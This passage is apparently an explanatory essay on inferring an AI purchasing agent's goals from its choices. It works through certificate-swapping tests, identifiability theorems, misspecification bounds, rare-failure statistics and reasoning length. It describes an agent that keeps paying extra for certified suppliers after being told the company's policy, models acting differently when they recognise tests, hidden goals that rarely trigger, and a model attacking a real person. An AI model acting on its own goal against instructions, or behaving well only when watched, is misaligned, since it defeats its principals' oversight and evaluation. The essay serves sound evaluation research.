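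Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model says it is in a simulation, because models sometimes say this in real use too. Mythos 5, for example, said it while attacking a real person. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret, and the best an investigator can do is make the test as similar as possible to ordinary work. For the purchasing agent, this means editing real orders instead of inventing dramatic ones.

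### Moving the labour certificate

On each of the ten remaining orders, supplier A's quote includes a certificate stating that an outside body has inspected its working conditions. The agent mentions the certificate in its reasoning in some runs but not others, so the investigator treats the certificate's influence on the agent's choice as a hypothesis. None of the small-gap orders came with a certificate, which would explain why the errors there did not favour A.

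The investigator edits the ten orders and runs each version 30 times. In every version, the agent makes the choice shown below in at least 27 of the 30 runs of each order.

| Supplier with a certificate | Supplier that costs $100 more | Agent buys from |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | A | B |
| B | B | B |
| Neither | A | B |
| Both | A | B |

When the investigator moves the certificate to B, the agent buys from B. But B is also cheaper on these orders, so this result alone does not show that the certificate outweighs the price. The investigator then swaps the prices as well, and the agent pays $100 more to buy from B. An agent loyal to A would have bought from A, which is now cheaper. When both suppliers have a certificate, or neither does, the agent picks the cheaper one. Renaming the suppliers does not change its choices.

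The agent is therefore paying for the certificate. If its β is still 0.085, it treats the certificate as worth at least $126, by the same calculation. The investigator could measure the value more directly by widening the price gap until the agent switches.

The agent may still be trying to serve the company. Many firms prefer suppliers with good working conditions, and the agent might have assumed that this one does too, even though the agent's score counts only money saved. The investigator restores the original quotes and adds a sentence to the instructions saying that the company does not want certificates considered. On seven of the ten orders, the agent now buys from B in at least 27 of 30 runs. On the other three, it still buys from A at least that often.

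Any new instruction might have made the agent more careful about price, so the investigator replaces the sentence with one of similar length, saying that the company does not want packaging considered. The agent goes back to buying from A on all ten orders, so the seven changes came from what the first sentence said about certificates. The agent had probably misjudged what the company wanted on those seven orders. But an agent that valued certificates for their own sake and put instructions first would also have switched.

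For the three orders that did not change, the investigator moves the sentence about certificates next to the quotes, in case the agent had lost track of it. The investigator also separately asks the agent what the company's policy is. The agent states the policy correctly every time but still pays $100 more for the certified supplier.

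## What behaviour alone cannot settle

The obvious explanation for the three remaining orders is that the purchasing agent has a goal of its own. But someone could still claim that the agent wants only to save money and has an odd weakness that makes it overpay when only the more expensive supplier has a certificate. Observing more choices would not refute this, because they could extend the description of the weakness to cover whatever the agent did next.

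### Every choice fits many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. They describe an agent with a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. If π is the agent's complete rule for what to do in each situation, a planner and a reward function fit the agent when

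p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose an agent chooses between suppliers A and B and always buys from A. At least four descriptions fit.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | How the agent chooses | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | It wants A and gets it |
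| −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | It wants to avoid A and always fails |
| 0 | 0 | Buys from A regardless | It wants nothing and follows a habit |
| 0 | 100 | Takes the lower reward | It wants to save $100 and always fails |

Similar descriptions fit an agent with a complicated record. If we award a point for whatever the agent does in each situation and nothing for anything else, the agent perfectly pursues a very odd goal. Subtracting that point instead makes the same behaviour a complete failure. Experiments such as moving the certificate would not narrow the choice between these descriptions either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows how the agent would act in every situation.

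When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour alone never has to be much longer than the program for the simplest pair. The odd descriptions need only a short addition to that program, such as "award a point for whatever this does", so they are always among the simplest. Reversing a goal and its planner takes only two minus signs, so a program for an agent that competently seeks certificates is about as long as one for an agent that wants to avoid them and always fails.

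They also argue that the description people would find reasonable is more complex than the odd ones. This is only a conjecture, and intuitive judgements about rationality are hard to measure. A reasonable description could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce equally complicated behaviour. The same reasoning would apply to physics, where one could describe the universe's history as an empty beginning plus a law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists have made progress. However, the argument about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture.

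### What the tests assume

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Their theorem therefore rules out inferring goals from behaviour alone, but it does not rule out inferring them from behaviour combined with such assumptions.

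We can still predict what the agent will do, since all the descriptions that fit its behaviour make the same predictions. Those predictions diverge if someone changes the agent itself. Training it to make fewer mistakes would leave a competent certificate-seeker paying for certificates, but the perfect failure, which pays for them only by mistake, would start avoiding them.

Each test of the purchasing agent relied on an assumption about what the investigator was changing or measuring.

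| Test | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Rerunning an order | The runs are independent and differ only in their random draws |
| Swapping the suppliers on the page | The order of the list tells the agent nothing about prices or the company's wishes |
| Fitting a model of noisy choice | The investigator knows the payoffs and the form of the noise |
| Testing skills separately | The agent tries equally hard in the test and in the task |
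| Converting euros to dollars | Conversion changes what the agent can work out, not what it wants |
| Renaming the quote files | File names affect which quote the agent opens first, not which supplier it wants |
| Moving the certificate | The move changes who offers the certificate, not how well the agent compares prices |
| Asking about company policy | The agent answers honestly and has the same belief when it buys |

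To exclude the perfect failure, the investigator must also assume that the agent chooses in a similar way across orders. The agent buys from the cheaper supplier when neither has a certificate, so it can act on a comparison correctly. It would be strange if it reliably did the opposite of what it wanted only when a certificate was involved, but the investigator cannot rule this out from its choices alone.

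Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent pursues it perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* considers such assumptions unlikely to hold for language models. An investigator can at least check some weaker assumptions, as with the control sentence about packaging.

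### How wrong a model of mistakes can be

An investigator who has roughly the right model of an agent's mistakes may still infer the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analysed how large the error can be. They suppose that the agent turns its true reward function into behaviour by one rule, g, while the observer assumes another, f. The observer then infers a reward function that satisfies

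f(R_inferred) = g(R_true)

The distance between the two reward functions ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if both rank all possible behaviours in the same order, and 1 if the rankings are opposite.

| What the observer gets wrong | How far off the inferred goal can be |
|---|---|
| The rationality parameter β, by any amount | 0 |
| The agent's behaviour, very slightly | Almost 1 |
| How much the agent discounts future rewards, very slightly | At least about 0.5 |
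| What the agent's actions lead to, very slightly | At least about 0.5 |

If the agent follows the Boltzmann model exactly and the observer knows its behaviour perfectly, an error in β doesn't change the ranking of the inferred payoffs. Halving β, for example, only doubles them. Ghosal and colleagues' warning about setting β too high still applies to agents with other biases. An error in β can also change the inferred size of a preference in dollars. If the purchasing agent's β were half of 0.085, the certificate would have to be worth at least $152 to it, not $126.

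Small errors about behaviour matter most when an agent hardly cares which option it gets. With a β of 0.085 and equal prices, an agent with a five-cent preference for A would choose A 50.1% of the time, and one with a five-cent preference for B would choose A 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in these rates is enough to confuse two agents with opposite goals. The purchasing agent's choices on the last three orders are much less ambiguous, since it picks the certified supplier at least nine times in ten.

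A small error in the assumed discount rate can hide a large error in the inferred goal. Suppose the observer believes that an agent values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Paying $900 now to receive $1,000 next year is then worth nothing to the agent, so adding this exchange to its supposed goal changes none of the observer's predictions. If the true figure is 91 cents, the exchange is worth $10, and one a thousand times larger is worth $10,000, though the observer would still value both at zero. This matters for agents whose actions affect later situations, but not for one-off purchases.

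Being wrong about which options an agent considered can also be catastrophic, according to earlier work discussed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The investigator would have made this mistake if they had inferred that the agent preferred A from the five orders on which it never opened B's quote.

These are worst-case results, so a small modelling error can ruin the inference but often won't. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible goals in advance may help. The investigator did this by considering only a few candidate goals, such as loyalty to A and a preference for certificates, but this works only if the true goal is among them.

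### Consistent mistakes without a goal

A tempting rule is that systematic deviations reveal goals and random ones reveal incompetence. It fails in both directions.

People's mistakes often lean one way because they use mental shortcuts, or heuristics. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, even though nobody has the goal of matching prices to those digits. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

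False beliefs can have a similar effect, as they did for the optimists Chan and colleagues simulated. The purchasing agent might wrongly believe that buying from a certified supplier saves the company more than $100 in replacements for faulty goods. It would then pay extra to buy from whichever supplier was certified, because it was trying to save money.

To test this, the investigator adds a line to the three orders stating that both suppliers replace faulty goods for free and that the agent's score depends only on the quoted price. The agent still buys from the certified supplier in at least 27 of 30 runs of each order. This makes a false belief about replacements unlikely, but the agent could have another false belief that nobody has thought to test.

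### Goals that rarely show

A rare deliberate error has a variance share close to 1, so it looks like noise. It may also never appear during testing.

Suppose an agent misbehaves on a fraction r of independent runs. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an investigator needs enough clean runs that a rate of one in 1,000 would produce them at most 5% of the time:

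0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The investigator therefore needs 2,995 clean runs. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the rule of three, a shortcut used by drug-safety specialists. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. By this rule, thirty clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

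The runs also have to be independent examples of the agent's work. Suppose that one order in 500 triggers a hidden goal and that the agent then acts on it half the time, for an overall rate of one in 1,000. An investigator who tests 3,000 different orders once each has a 5% chance of never seeing the agent act on the goal. Testing 100 orders 30 times each also takes 3,000 runs, but has an 82% chance of including no order that triggers the goal. More runs will not reveal the goal if the tests never create the conditions that trigger it.

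Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an investigator's mind. After 520 prompts with no harmful response, the odds that the harm rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 fall only to 0.77 times their previous value. The odds that it is one in 100 rather than one in 200 fall to 0.07 times their previous value.

A more discriminating test can help more than a longer one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure provokes harmful behaviour 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. If one run provokes no harmful behaviour, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. The passive test at the one-in-1,000 rate would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. An investigator who suspects that certificates matter should therefore add them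 to orders instead of waiting for them to appear.

Developers can also estimate the risk of outputs that have not yet appeared. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt would produce a particular harmful output. They fitted a trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes the test prompts resemble those in later use, so it would miss a trigger that never appears in the test.

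Kaur points out that a model able to recognise tests may follow a single strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it. Thousands of clean test runs could then all result from that inference and reveal little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Response times and reasoning length

The time someone takes to choose can provide information that the choice does not. An agent could mostly buy from A without preferring it on average, if A usually seemed slightly better and occasionally far worse (see the section on noisy choice). Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove in *Time Will Tell* that response times can rule out such lopsided noise.

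The argument relies on the well-established finding that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In the example, the agent chooses B only when A seems terrible, so it should make those choices very quickly. If it makes them slowly, the noise cannot have the shape assumed in the example.

Suppose someone chooses x with probability p, which is above one half, and otherwise chooses y. Let F(x)(t) be the fraction of choices of x that take no longer than t, and define F(y)(t) in the same way. The choices reveal that x is at least as good as y on average if

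F(y)(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F(x)(t) for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p simplifies the condition to a requirement that, within every time limit, at least as many runs have ended in x as in y. If an agent chose A (x) in 27 of 30 runs and B (y) in the other three, the condition would fail if the three B runs were the quickest but hold if they were the slowest.

To see why this works, let v be how much better x seems than y on a particular occasion. A decision is quick when v is large in either direction, so the condition means that v is at least as likely to be above any positive number z as below −z. Adding this up over all values of z gives

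E[v] = ∫₀^∞ [P(v ≥ z) − P(v ≤ −z)] dz ≥ 0

On average, then, x seems to the agent at least as good as y, whatever the shape of the noise. But we cannot tell from this whether the agent prefers x or misperceives it. Someone who misreads x's price may choose it as easily and quickly as someone who really likes it.

A language model's response time depends partly on server load, so the length of its reasoning is a more natural measure. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1 reasoned longer on problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to choosing the best explanation.

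In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, Davidson (2025) studied choices without a correct answer, which are closer to preferences. People and six models decided which of two social media posts more clearly violated a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. Average human times and reasoning lengths correlated at 0.85 to 0.93 across pairs of slurs, but at only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions. An investigator would therefore need many runs to learn much from reasoning length.

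Other results suggest that reasoning length depends heavily on training. Hu and Wang found that changing the effort setting of two GPT-OSS models barely affected how closely their reasoning lengths matched human times. They also cite work in which the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.34 in models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod and Stechly (2025) trained small models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search program. On unfamiliar problems, the models' reasoning length only loosely matched the number of steps the program needed.

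Long reasoning can also mean that a model is stuck. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same visual puzzles. People spent longer on their successful attempts, while models wrote more in their failed ones.

To apply the condition from *Time Will Tell*, an investigator needs to know that an agent reasons for less time when it sees a bigger difference between the same two options. The studies above mostly compare different problems, so they do not establish this. The investigator could first check, on orders without certificates, whether the agent's reasoning gets steadily shorter as the price gap grows. If it doesn't, the length of the reasoning should not count as evidence about the agent's preferences.

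### Training history and the inside of the model

Knowing how developers trained an agent can make some explanations more plausible before any test. With starting odds of 1 to 20, the single test result in the earlier example made a goal only 17% likely. If the investigator learns that the developers rewarded the model for recommending ethical suppliers, the starting odds might be 1 to 4, and the same result would make a goal 50% likely. But a model can learn something other than what its developers rewarded, so its training history doesn't prove that it has the goal.

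Developers can also train a copy of a model to have a known goal and check whether the tests find it, much as Buchanan and Foster did with risk aversion. If the tests find the goal, the assumptions behind them are more credible, although a goal that developers train directly into a model may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident.

Looking inside the model could help separate descriptions that predict the same behaviour. A developer could check whether the model internally represents the correct price of the certified supplier while it is buying. If it does, a misread price is a less likely explanation. But the model might not use that information, as the probes of the grid-world agent illustrated, so the developer should also change the represented price and see whether the choice changes. Even then, someone has to decide which internal quantities count as a goal. A company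 that rents a commercial model usually cannot run these experiments itself and would need the developer's help.
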